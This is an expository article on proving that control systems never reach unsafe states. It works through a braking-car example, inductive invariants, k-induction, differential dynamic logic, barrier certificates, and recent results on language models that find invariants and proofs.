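# Proving that a control system never reaches an unsafe state, and using such proofs for adaptive and learning-based control

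## What it means to claim that a system never reaches an unsafe state

A control system steers something physical by repeatedly measuring it and acting on it. Engineers call the thing under control the plant and the device that picks the actions the controller. Together they form a closed loop, in which each affects the other over time. Some requirements on such a system rule out particular events, such as a car hitting what is in front of it or two aircraft coming too close. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that such requirements hold for every behaviour of a model, not only for the behaviours someone has tried. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015), a tutorial for a program that builds and checks such proofs, lists cars, trains, aircraft and surgical robots among the systems to which researchers have applied the method.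 Proofs become harder to obtain and to interpret when the controller is trained on data or keeps changing while it runs.

### A car and an obstacle

A car drives along a straight lane towards a stationary obstacle. Let d be the distance to the obstacle and v the car's speed. At least once every T seconds, the controller reads d and v and picks an acceleration a from −B (full braking) to A (maximum acceleration). The car keeps that acceleration until the next decision. Quesel and colleagues work through nearly the same example, with a stop sign instead of the obstacle. For illustration, take B = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.5 s.

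The state of this system is the pair (d, v), because the laws of motion determine everything else from d, v and the later choices of a. A transition leads from one state to another that the car can reach within a single control cycle. After t seconds at acceleration a, the speed is v + at and the distance is d − vt − ½at², as long as the car has not yet stopped. Braking cannot make the car reverse, so v never drops below zero. The time t can be anything from 0 to T, so states between two decisions also count. A run is a sequence of states that begins in a permitted starting state and moves by transitions, and the reachable set contains every state that occurs in some run.

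The unsafe set contains the states that the car must never enter, here those with d < 0, so a car that stops with its bumper exactly at the obstacle is still safe. The claim "the car never hits the obstacle" means exactly that the reachable set and the unsafe set have no state in common.

Suppose the car is 45 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. Full braking stops it in v²/(2B) = 40 m, with 5 m to spare. Suppose instead that the controller picks full acceleration for one cycle. Half a second later the car is at 34.75 m and 21 m/s, and it now needs 44.1 m to stop. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it hits the obstacle about 2.3 seconds later at 9.7 m/s. The state (34.75, 21) lies outside the unsafe set, but every run through it ends in a collision, so checking that the present state is safe is not enough.

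In *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems*, Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues (2013) define the unsafe set for two aircraft as x² + y² ≤ 25, where x and y are one aircraft's position relative to the other, in miles. They also show the larger region from which a conflict follows whether the aircraft flies on, turns left or turns right.

No program can decide, for every model of this sort, whether it can reach an unsafe state. The car is a hybrid system, meaning that it combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, and Clark and colleagues cite a proof that reachability is undecidable even for very simple hybrid systems, in which the continuous variables change at only two constant rates. Every practical method therefore has a limitation. Some tools accept only restricted classes of model. Others compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable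 state and possibly some unreachable ones, so they can raise false alarms. KeYmaera needs a human to guide the proof when its automatic search fails.

### Safety, liveness and the parked car

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which require that something never happен, from liveness properties, which require that something does happen. In one of his examples, one process adds messages to a buffer with room for b messages, and another removes them. It is a safety property that the buffer always holds between 0 and b messages.

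Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined the distinction precisely in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run ends, and a property as the set of sequences that satisfy it.

- A property P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation whatever could bring the run back into P.
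- P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch has at least one continuation that satisfies P.

"The distance never falls below zero" is a safety property. The collision above is a finite counterexample, a few seconds of motion that anyone can replay and check by arithmetic and that no later driving can undo. "The car eventually comes to rest" is a liveness property, and no finite recording can refute it, because a car that has driven for an hour may still stop in the next minute. "The car comes to rest within 60 seconds" is a safety property if the state includes a clock, because any violation is visible at the sixtieth second.

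To prove a safety property, one usually finds an invariant, a condition that holds in every reachable state. To prove a liveness property, one shows that some quantity keeps falling and cannot fall forever. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "stop before the obstacle" combines "never pass the obstacle" and "eventually stop".

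A safety property can never require that anything happen, so a car that stands still forever satisfies "never hit the obstacle". The stop-sign controller of Quesel and colleagues rightly allows a stopped car to stay stopped (a = 0 when v = 0), and their proof covers a controller that always takes this option. A proof of collision avoidance is therefore no evidence that the car is useful, which needs a separate proof or trial. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) uses proof for both safety and usefulness. It studies Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for the distances that self-driving cars should keep. It proves the absence of collisions for motion along the lane, and proves in a separate theorem that the rules are optimal.

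### Why testing cannot establish "never"

Tests cover only some of a system's runs, but the claim is about all of them. Lamport wanted proofs because concurrent processes can interleave in so many orders that exhaustive testing is impossible. The car is even harder to test exhaustively, since d and v are real numbers and there are infinitely many starting states. Testing is still a good way to find failures, which Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) say is typically done in simulation, but a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none.

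A tester might try to show only that failures are extremely rare. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA consider a program that receives K inputs per hour and fails on each with a small constant probability p. Failures then occur at a rate of about λ = Kp per hour, and the probability of running for n hours without one is e^(−λn). After n hours without a failure, the tester can reject, with 95% confidence, every failure rate that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives an upper bound of λ = ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. A thousand hours without a failure therefore supports a bound of about three failures per thousand hours. The bound shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

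The requirement in civil aviation is much stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote a limit of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for transport aircraft. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one test vehicle or 340 years for a fleet of a thousand running continuously. Butler and Finelli use a slightly different target, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour mission, and get an expected test time of more than a million years for one copy and 114 years for ten thousand copies. The requirement is not excessive, because Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system that just meets it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries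 many critical systems.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning, by asking how an observer should revise a prior belief. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for t hours without failure should give only even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. Anyone who is confident of a billion failure-free hours after a thousand hours of testing was already confident before the test, and has to justify that earlier confidence.

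Engineers have looked for ways around this, most naturally through redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, independently of one another, a system that takes their majority vote fails on only about three inputs in a trillion. This calculation depends on the failures being independent, but Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. To show that joint failures are rare enough in a particular system, a tester would need the same impossible number of hours as before.

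Simulation much faster than real time has done more to shift the limit. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their argument and accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks each run as a pass or a failure can be trusted. They add that they never set a fixed numerical limit for all systems, though some readers had supposed they did. Their position seems right, and it leaves the 3/n rule intact, because the rule counts hours of evidence and an hour in a doubtful simulator is weaker evidence than an hour on the road.

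All of this assumes that the system under test stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini argue that after a repair, the only way to be confident that no new fault was introduced seems to be another long period of failure-free running. Butler and Finelli note that if the probability of failure varies with time, a tester has to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing. Their point fully applies to controllers that learn, although they were not writing about them.

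### Fixed, frozen and changing controllers

What a proof has to cover depends on what sits in the controller's place.

A conventional fixed controller follows a rule that a person wrote down. For the car, the rule might be to brake at B unless one more cycle of full acceleration would still leave room to stop, in which case the controller may choose freely. A prover can split such a rule into cases and handle each by algebra. It can also leave A, B and T as symbols, so that one proof covers every car whose values meet the stated conditions.

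A trained controller that is frozen before use is also a fixed function from (d, v) to an acceleration. The state is the same pair as before, the transitions are just as definite, and the proof does not depend on how the training went. The proof is difficult because the function is typically a neural network, with many numerical weights that nobody chose with a proof in mind. The network does not reduce to a short list of cases, so the prover has to bound its output over whole regions of (d, v), including combinations of distance and speed that never came up in training.

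If the controller changes during operation, the state must include the parameters it adjusts, written θ. The car's next move now depends on θ, so the state is (d, v, θ), and every transition includes the rule that updates θ. A proof for one value of θ does not carry over to later values. In *Formally Analyzing Adaptive Flight Control*, Tiwari models adaptive flight control as an ordinary control loop with a learning module added. The weights of the module's neural network are state variables with their own differential equation. The difficulties he lists include unknown initial weights and an unknown model of the aircraft. The aircraft model is unknown because the network is meant to compensate for damage, and nobody knows in advance how damage will change the way an aircraft flies. Similarly, a car's controller could estimate its own braking power B on a wet road. This is useful when B is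 uncertain, but if the estimate is too high, the car brakes too late.

Whether a controller counts as frozen or changing depends on when it is updated. A manufacturer that retrains a network every night and installs the result each morning produces a series of frozen controllers, and could in principle prove each one safe before the car leaves the garage. If the controller updates itself while the car is driving, there is no time to prove each new version safe. Either a proof made beforehand has to cover every θ that the update rule can produce, or something outside the controller has to keep the car safe.

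### Assumptions, system and claim

Every theorem about any of these controllers has the same form:

**Under assumptions A1 to An, system S satisfies claim C.**

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a claim of dependability is useful only if it is explicit, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. For the car, S is the control rule and the equations of motion, and C is that d ≥ 0 in every reachable state. The assumptions are that the car starts with room to stop, that the brakes deliver at least B and the engine at most A, that the controller decides at least every T seconds, that its readings of d and v are correct, and that the obstacle does not move.

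A proof about an adaptive controller can depend heavily on its assumptions. Tiwari wanted to prove his properties for any damage at all but found this impossible, so he states his results in the form "We will verify … assuming that …". One result is that the aircraft's tracking error, the gap between the desired and actual rates of rotation, eventually stays bounded, assuming that the network's correction stays within a fixed distance of the true effect of the damage. This is a real theorem, but it assumes that the network learns well enough, which is what a sceptic would question.

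Assumptions can also be too strong, which is easy to miss. If they contradict one another, no run satisfies them all, and any claim follows. The models of Quesel and colleagues discard every run that fails a built-in test, so a test that is too strict can make a proof succeed by leaving no runs to check. They advise that a test should rule out only runs that the real system could not produce.

Even a sound proof from sensible assumptions only proves something about a model of the system or, as Tiwari put it on a slide, "You verify what you model". Littlewood and Strigini made the same point in 1993 and thought this limit more fundamental than the risk of a mistake in the proof, which better tools can reduce. In other branches of engineering, designers allow for the gap between model and product by adding a margin, such as a thicker beam, but software has no obvious equivalent. It is hard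 to say how often the gap matters in practice because, as Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011, nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

Strauss and Mitsch narrow the gap by checking the model while the car drives. From the proved model they derive a monitor, a formula that tests whether the model could have gone from one measurement to the next. If it could, and the run began in a permitted state, the theorem also covers the new state. If the test fails, the theorem no longer applies. For example, a car 45 m from the obstacle brakes from 20 m/s on a wet road, where its brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² the proof assumed. After half a second its speed is 18 m/s, but the model allows at most 17.5 m/s, so the monitor detects the mismatch. The car is then 35.5 m from the obstacle and needs 40.5 m to stop.

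## Proof by induction over the system's steps

A run of the car can last for any number of control cycles, and a safety proof has to cover them all. Induction does this by examining a single step. One chooses a condition J on the state and proves three things about it, which Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, give in much this form:

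- J holds in every permitted starting state.
- If J holds in a state, it also holds in every state that one transition can reach from there.
- J holds in no unsafe state.

J is true at the start and every transition preserves it, so by induction it is true after every step of the run. A condition with these two properties is called an inductive invariant. Since no unsafe state satisfies J, the run never enters one. Most of the work is in checking the transitions, but each check involves only a state and its successor, so a claim about driving indefinitely reduces to algebra about a single half-second step.

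### Strengthening a condition that is true but too weak

One safe controller brakes fully unless the car would still have room to stop after another cycle of full acceleration. The car never hits the obstacle, so d ≥ 0 holds in every reachable state. The proof still fails if J is d ≥ 0, because some states that satisfy d ≥ 0 lead to states that don't. For example, if d = 0.1 m and v = 20 m/s, the car covers 20 × 0.5 − ½ × 5 × 0.5² = 9.375 m in the next half second even under full braking, and ends up 9.275 m past the obstacle.

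The car never gets into this state, because the controller would have started braking about 40 m earlier. But d ≥ 0 does not rule the state out, and the induction step has to work for every state that satisfies J, reachable or not. In *CIll*, Su, Bu and colleagues (2026) call such a state a counterexample to induction. They point out that if the property is true, every counterexample to induction is unreachable, so a stronger J can exclude it without excluding any state the system can reach.

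The stronger condition here is v² ≤ 2Bd. Dividing by 2B gives v²/(2B) ≤ d, which means the car has room to stop. The condition excludes the troublesome state, where v² is 400 and 2Bd is only 2 × 5 × 0.1 = 1. It also excludes every unsafe state, because v² is never negative and the condition therefore keeps d from being negative. It holds at the start by assumption. We must still show that both of the controller's choices preserve it.

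Suppose first that the car brakes at B for t seconds. The distance to the obstacle shrinks by vt − ½Bt². The braking distance shrinks by the same amount, from v²/(2B) to (v − Bt)²/(2B), so if the car had room to stop before, it still does.

If the car instead accelerates at A for a full cycle, its speed rises to v + AT and its distance falls to d − vT − ½AT². It still has room to stop if

(v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ d − vT − ½AT².

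Expanding the square and collecting terms gives the condition on the state before the cycle:

**d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv).**

The expression AT²/2 + Tv is the distance the car covers during the cycle. Multiplied by A/B, it is the extra braking distance the car needs because it has sped up. With B = 5, A = 2, T = 0.5 and v = 20, the condition requires 40 + 1.4 × 10.25 = 54.35 m.

A car that starts 54.35 m from an obstacle and accelerates for half a second covers 10.25 m. It is then 44.1 m from the obstacle and moving at 21 m/s. Its braking distance is 21²/10 = 44.1 m, so it stops exactly at the obstacle.

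A programmer could easily add the distance covered in the cycle to the braking distance for the car's speed before it accelerates, and so allow acceleration as close as 50.25 m from the obstacle. Half a second later the car would be 40 m away at 21 m/s, and it would hit the obstacle at 6.4 m/s. Tests can miss this mistake if the controller never makes a decision at a distance between the wrong threshold and the right one, but the induction step fails immediately.

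The controller may also accelerate more gently or decide again sooner. Accelerating at a for t seconds reduces the margin by (a/B + 1)(at²/2 + tv). This loss grows with both a and t, so full acceleration for the full cycle is the worst case, and the formula covers the others. The same formula can serve as an override rule for an unverified controller.

The invariant contains many states that the car will never visit, such as 300 m/s at a distance of 10 km. The proof is still valid because it needs only a set that includes the reachable states, excludes the unsafe ones and has no transition leading out of it.

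### Assuming more than one safe step

Su and colleagues give a small example in which a circuit adds three numbers, a, b and c, in two different orders. At one clock tick it stores a + b and c in one pair of registers, and a + c and b in another. At the next tick it adds up each pair and stores the two totals. The totals always agree, but this property is not inductive. In some states the present totals agree while the registers hold unrelated numbers, so the next totals differ. They repair the proof by adding a helper condition that the two pairs of registers have equal sums.

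Another remedy is k-induction, which keeps the condition unchanged but assumes more about earlier states. One proves that no run violates the condition within its first k states, and that whenever k consecutive states satisfy it, the next one does too. Ordinary induction is the case k = 1. For the circuit, k = 2 is enough, because after any tick the registers hold sums of the same three numbers.

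Whether any k works for the car depends on the model. Suppose the car cannot exceed 40 m/s and every step lasts exactly half a second. A car about to hit the obstacle has lacked room to stop all along, so it has been braking the whole time. Braking from 40 m/s to a standstill takes 16 steps, so such a car would have stopped by the 17th consecutive state with d ≥ 0. The plain condition d ≥ 0 is therefore provable with k = 17. Without a speed limit, no k works, because a faster car can always brake for longer. The same is true if steps can be arbitrarily short, as they can in the original model. The condition v² ≤ 2Bd can be proved without these restrictions.

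Rushby (2010), in *Formal Methods And Argument-based Safety Cases*, writes both parts of k-induction as formulas for a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The first formula describes a run of up to k steps that starts in a permitted state and violates the condition. If the solver finds values for it, those values describe a real failure step by step. The second formula describes k consecutive states that satisfy the condition, followed by one that violates it, and this run can start from any state. If neither formula has a solution, the condition is proved. If only the second has one, the question is still open, and the engineer can raise k or strengthen the condition.

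The solvers that Rushby describes combine a search over true-or-false values with procedures for arithmetic. In his example, the solver has to satisfy three requirements: x ≤ y or y = 5; x < 0 or y ≤ x; and x ≠ y. It first treats each comparison as a true-or-false variable and picks x ≤ y, y ≤ x and x ≠ y. The arithmetic procedure finds that these three cannot all hold, and the solver adds that fact to its search. Its next choice leads to the solution x = −3, y = 1. If the solver runs out of choices, there is no solution, and when it is checking an induction step, the lack of a solution proves the step. In *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby applies such a tool to a self-checking pair, in which a third component compares the outputs of two computers.

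### Programs that contain differential equations

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for hybrid systems, in which a program controls continuous motion. In it, the car looks like this:

```
( ( a := −B
    ∪ ?(v = 0); a := 0
    ∪ ?(d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)); a := *; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A) );
  t := 0;
  { d' = −v, v' = a, t' = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T } )*
```

The symbol ∪ means a choice, a question mark introduces a test that discards any run that fails it, and a := * sets a to any value. The controller can brake, keep the car still if it has already stopped, or choose any value of a if the distance is large enough. The line in braces describes the motion, which follows the differential equations for any length of time, as long as the car doesn't roll backwards and the clock t has not passed T. The final star repeats everything any number of times.

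If car stands for this program, the safety claim is v² ≤ 2Bd → [car] d ≥ 0, assuming B is positive and A, T and the initial speed are not negative. Here [car] means "after every run of car". The loop can end after any round and the motion can end at any moment, so the claim covers every instant of the drive.

KeYmaera X, the successor to the prover KeYmaera, breaks such a formula down using one rule for each construct. For the loop, the user or an automatic search supplies J, and the rule produces the three obligations from the start of this section. A choice splits the proof into cases, and a test becomes an assumption. This leaves only differential equations and arithmetic. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses the same kind of loop to model a vehicle that follows waypoints. It describes KeYmaera X's automatic commands for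 solving the differential equations and for passing the arithmetic over real numbers to the Wolfram Engine, a commercial mathematics program.

The car's equations have simple solutions, so KeYmaera X can insert the formulas for d and v and finish by algebra. Most physical systems have more complicated solutions, which may involve exponentials or have no formula. Algorithms that can settle every question about polynomials do not extend to these solutions. The alternative is to reason directly about rates of change.

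Let m = d − v²/(2B) be the car's margin. By the ordinary rules of calculus,

m' = d' − vv'/B = −v(1 + a/B).

Under full braking a = −B, so m' = 0 and the margin stays constant. Showing this doesn't require calculating the car's position over time. During a cycle that begins at speed v₀, the speed after t seconds is at most v₀ + At, so the margin falls at a rate of at most (v₀ + At)(1 + A/B). Over T seconds the loss is at most (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv₀), which is the term from the safe-distance condition. This version of the proof is also more general, since it still works if the acceleration fluctuates within the cycle. Barrier certificates develop the same idea of following one function of the state along the motion.

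*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the proof cannot rely on solving the equations. A forest department has to keep populations of predators and prey above minimum levels forever. It can release more animals from time to time, but the intervals are unpredictable and may be arbitrarily long. The populations follow the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard nonlinear model with a balance point at which both rates of change are zero. If both populations begin at or below the balance point, the department can top them up to exactly that point, and they will stay there however long the next interval lasts. The loop invariant is that each population lies between its minimum and its balance value. The proof takes 49 lines of commands in KeYmaera X.

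### Why finding the invariant is the hard part

The condition v² ≤ 2Bd takes a few lines to check once someone has written it down. According to Cao and colleagues, the main difficulty is finding a suitable condition, which can take an expert weeks or months for distributed protocols.

A candidate can be too weak or too strong. If it is too weak, it admits states that lead to a violation, as d ≥ 0 does. Excluding those states adds a condition to J that every transition must also preserve, which may require adding another. If the candidate is too strong, it excludes states that the system reaches. Cao and colleagues saw this with a protocol in which several computers vote on whether to commit a transaction. If a computer votes yes and then crashes, the coordinator aborts even though every vote was yes. This violates the plausible condition that the coordinator sends an abort signal only if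 some computer has not voted yes.

No algorithm can find invariants for all systems, even for plain programs without continuous motion. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. If we end any program with a line that raises a flag, the safety property "the flag never goes up" holds exactly when the program runs forever. An algorithm that decided every safety property would therefore solve the halting problem. Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, likewise trace the undecidability of finding loop invariants to the undecidability of program behaviour in general.

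Every safe system has an inductive invariant, namely its reachable set, but that set can be difficult to write down. In any language for which a computer can always check the three obligations, some safe programs have no invariant. Otherwise, one could try every condition in the language in turn while also running the program in search of a violation. One of the two searches would always succeed, which would decide every safety property, and no algorithm can do that.

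None of this prevents a proof for a particular system, such as the car. Engineers also don't have to work with arbitrary programs, because they can design a controller around an invariant from the beginning, as was done to get the car's rule for accelerating. For systems with finitely many states, such as digital circuits, the question is decidable, and the obstacle is the size of the system. Su and colleagues report that 46 problems in the 2025 hardware model checking competition remained unsolved by any tool entered.

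IC3, one of the most successful automatic methods for verifying hardware, builds its invariant piece by piece. It keeps a series of conditions, the first describing the starting states and each later one covering every state the system can reach in one more step. It looks for a state in the last condition from which a single step leads to a violation, and traces that state backwards through the earlier conditions. If the trace reaches a starting state, the property is false. If IC3 instead finds a state that cannot be reached in one step from the preceding condition, it adds a clause that rules out that state and as many similar states as possible. When two neighbouring conditions become identical, they form an inductive invariant.

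This works well only if the invariant has a short description in the tool's language. For the adding circuit, Su and colleagues calculate that the number of clauses standard IC3 needs grows exponentially with the number of bits, although a person can write the same condition as one short equation.

### What automatic tools and AI systems achieve

The broadest evidence on fully automatic proof comes from SV-COMP, a yearly competition for program verifiers. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on the latest round, which gave each tool 15 minutes of processor time per task. In the category closest to this section's subject, the tool must determine whether a C program can ever reach a designated error. The winner, CPAchecker, solved 8,053 of 14,375 tasks (56%), with two false alarms and no wrong proofs.

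A wrong proof is the worst outcome for safety, and the competition's organisers deduct 32 points for one while awarding 2 for a correct proof. The best tools rarely make this error. UAutomizer, the overall winner for C, solved 16,550 tasks and declared three faulty programs correct. A newcomer that came third for concurrent programs solved 2,473 tasks and gave 22 wrong proofs, nearly one for every hundred tasks solved. It is therefore sensible to have a second program check the result. In many categories, a tool must submit a witness with its answer, typically containing the invariants it used, and earns points only if a separate validator confirms the witness.

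Checking an invariant is separate from finding it, so the invariant can come from an untrustworthy source, such as a large language model. A wrong suggestion wastes time, but a sound checker will reject it.

Language models have quickly become better at finding invariants. Akhond and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 210 small problems. It found a valid invariant for up to 78% of them when it had worked examples and many attempts. When they gave it one proof obligation at a time, it met the start condition 45% of the time and the end condition 40% of the time, but completed the induction step only 15% of the time. Newer reasoning models combined with a solver found invariants for every problem in Code2Inv, an established benchmark, according to *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025). In *Large Lemma Miners* (2025), Peled, Kroening and colleagues obtained correct induction proofs for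 90% of their circuit designs with at least one of their prompting methods.

A correct invariant may still not help prove the property. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, give the example of a program whose variable x must never equal 700. The invariant x > 0 is true but doesn't rule out 700. The invariant "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" does, because 700 is divisible by 7. They gave models 866 programs from SV-COMP, and the verifier UAutomizer confirmed that GPT-5.2's suggested invariant was correct for 710. With 500 seconds per program, however, these suggestions helped UAutomizer solve only one program that it could not solve alone. In 19 of the 50 timeouts they examined, the suggestion merely repeated the property to be proved. The suggestions helped more on a separate set of programs that UAutomizer could not solve alone in ten minutes. GPT-5.2's invariants led to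 24 proofs on that set, each in under five minutes.

Larger gains have come from giving the model a narrower job. Cao and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.6 write a complete invariant for the voting protocol, and it failed 44 times before time ran out. They then used IC3 to direct the work, so the model only had to propose clauses that exclude one particular bad state. This took two calls to the model and 171 seconds. The combined system found invariants for all 29 protocols they tried, including an industrial one on which the four older tools in their comparison failed. It finds the invariants on small instances with a fixed number of computers, and Cao and colleagues then proved that each invariant holds for any number of computers. Su and colleagues used a similar loop, which gives the model counterexamples to induction, to prove that two RISC-V processor cores comply with their instruction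 set. For the multiplication and division instructions, the proof replaces the real operations with simplified ones.

Kabra and colleagues' work is closest to control. They chose five hard problems with differential equations, including a train with air brakes and the cooling system of a nuclear power plant. KeYmaera X's own automation solved none of them. GPT-5 proposed proof commands and received feedback on where they failed. It solved two problems when given the full history of its attempts, and all five when it wrote itself a summary after each attempt. Each success took at most eight runs and $24 in model calls. An expert had once spent three days on the cooling system alone. Five problems are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that this kind of proof no longer always requires as much expert labour as it used to.

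AI systems can also write a program and its proof together. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tests agents on this task in the proof language Lean, using 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, completed 27 projects within the 90-minute limit. It proved 87% of the individual specifications, and those it missed tended to depend on a few invariants that it never found. In a few cases, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications, as designers of safety-critical controllers often do.

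As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in the specification matter more. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) examined CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems with formal specifications. Where the specification was sound, agents completed the whole task, including the proof, in up to 96% of cases. But in 80 of the 161 problems the reference specification was arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted each of these findings. Some such mistakes can be detected mechanically. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program could satisfy a given specification. This test misses specifications that can be satisfied but describe the wrong behaviour, so they also had people review every specification.

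## Proof by a function that separates safe from unsafe states

The proof for the car followed one quantity, the margin m = d − v²/(2B), and showed that it never becomes negative. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, turned this idea into a general method for systems that obey differential equations. The method needs a function φ of the state with three properties:

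- φ is at most zero in every permitted starting state.
- φ is positive in every unsafe state.
- Wherever φ is exactly zero, the motion does not increase it.

Such a function is called a barrier certificate. Its three properties match the three obligations of an induction proof, with φ ≤ 0 as the condition J. Continuous motion has no next step, so the induction step becomes a condition on the rate of change of φ. A run that starts with φ ≤ 0 can reach an unsafe state only by passing through φ = 0, where φ is not rising.

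If the state x = (x₁, …, xₙ) changes at the rates f₁(x), …, fₙ(x), the chain rule gives

φ' = (∂φ/∂x₁) f₁ + … + (∂φ/∂xₙ) fₙ.

This formula uses the equations of motion but not their solution. For a hybrid system, Prajna and Jadbabaie use one function per mode. They also require that if the old mode's function is at most zero before a switch, the new mode's function is at most zero after it.

### A room that stays near its target temperature

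Let x be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, in degrees, and suppose dx/dt = −x + w. The heating pulls x back towards zero, while w is a disturbance that can take any value between −0.5 and 0.5 at each moment. The room starts with |x| ≤ 1, and |x| ≥ 2 is unsafe. Take φ = x² − 2.25.

At the start φ is at most 1 − 2.25 = −1.25. In the unsafe set it is at least 4 − 2.25 = 1.75. It is zero where |x| = 1.5, and its rate of change is

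φ' = 2x(−x + w) = −2x² + 2xw.

At |x| = 1.5 the first term is −4.5 and the second is at most 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5, so φ falls at a rate of at least 3 for any allowed disturbance. The room's temperature therefore never gets 2 degrees away from its target. The proof does not determine exactly how far x can go, and in fact |x| never exceeds 1.

A system may still be safe when a function fails the test. For example, if the disturbance can reach 1.8, φ' can be as high as 0.9 at |x| = 1.5, so φ no longer proves safety, but x² − 3.61 still does.

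If the limit is exactly 2, the room is still safe, but no continuous function can serve as a certificate. With w = 2 throughout, a room that starts at x = 1 approaches 2 but never reaches it. A certificate would have to be at most zero throughout this run, so by continuity it would also be at most zero at x = 2, but it has to be positive there. *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (2017) shows that such borderline cases are the main exception, by proving that a certificate exists whenever the system is safe with some margin for error, the set of safe states is bounded, and the starting and unsafe sets don't touch.

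If w were random with no upper limit, the room could reach any temperature. Functions of this kind could then only bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of computing such bounds.

### Why the boundary needs care

The third property, as Prajna and Jadbabaie state it, is too weak to guarantee safety. Suppose dx/dt = 1, the system starts at x = −1, and x ≥ 1 is unsafe. The function φ = x³ is −1 at the start and at least 1 in the unsafe set. It is zero only at x = 0, where dφ/dt = 3x² = 0, so φ is not increasing there. All three conditions hold, but the system reaches the unsafe set after two seconds because φ stops rising only for an instant at x = 0.

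Nagumo's theorem, from the 1940s, gives the correct condition. Every run that starts in a closed set stays in it exactly when, at each point of the set's boundary, the velocity points into the set or along its edge. For the set φ ≤ 0, the sign of φ' shows which way the velocity points only if the gradient of φ (the vector of its partial derivatives) is nonzero on the boundary. The gradient of x³ is zero at x = 0, so φ' is zero there even though the velocity points out of the set. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) includes the nonzero-gradient requirement in its statement of the theorem.

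A nonzero gradient is still not enough if the equations have more than one solution from the same state. With dx/dt = √|x| and φ = x, the gradient is 1 and φ' = 0 at the boundary. A run from x = −1 reaches zero after two seconds, and it can then either stay there forever or move on to positive values. *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) therefore also requires the dynamics to be locally Lipschitz, which means that the velocities at two nearby states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. The function √|x| is infinitely steep at zero, so it is not locally Lipschitz there.

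A simpler remedy is to require φ' < 0 wherever φ = 0. *Vector Barrier Certificates and Comparison Systems* (Sogokon, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2018) describes such "strict" certificates. If φ ever became positive, there would be a last moment before that when it was zero. But φ would be falling at that moment, so it would have to reach zero again before becoming positive, which is a contradiction. The room meets this condition because φ' ≤ −3.

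A version by Prajna and Jadbabaie requires φ' ≤ 0 in every state, not only on the boundary. This condition is sound, but it excludes many choices of φ. In the room example, the disturbance can push x either way when |x| < 0.5, so φ must be constant there. A polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so no polynomial can prove the room safe in this way.

Sogokon and colleagues explain a looser condition, φ' ≤ λφ for a fixed number λ. This condition keeps φ from exceeding the solution of b' = λb, which never becomes positive if it starts at or below zero. With λ = −1, the function x² − 2.25 satisfies the condition in every state. This choice of λ lets φ rise while it is well below zero, but the limit on its rate of increase shrinks as φ approaches zero. In an example in *Permissive Barrier Certificates for Safe Stabilization Using Sum-of-squares* (2018), relaxing the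 condition this way inside the safe set certified a much larger region.

### Which inputs keep the system safe

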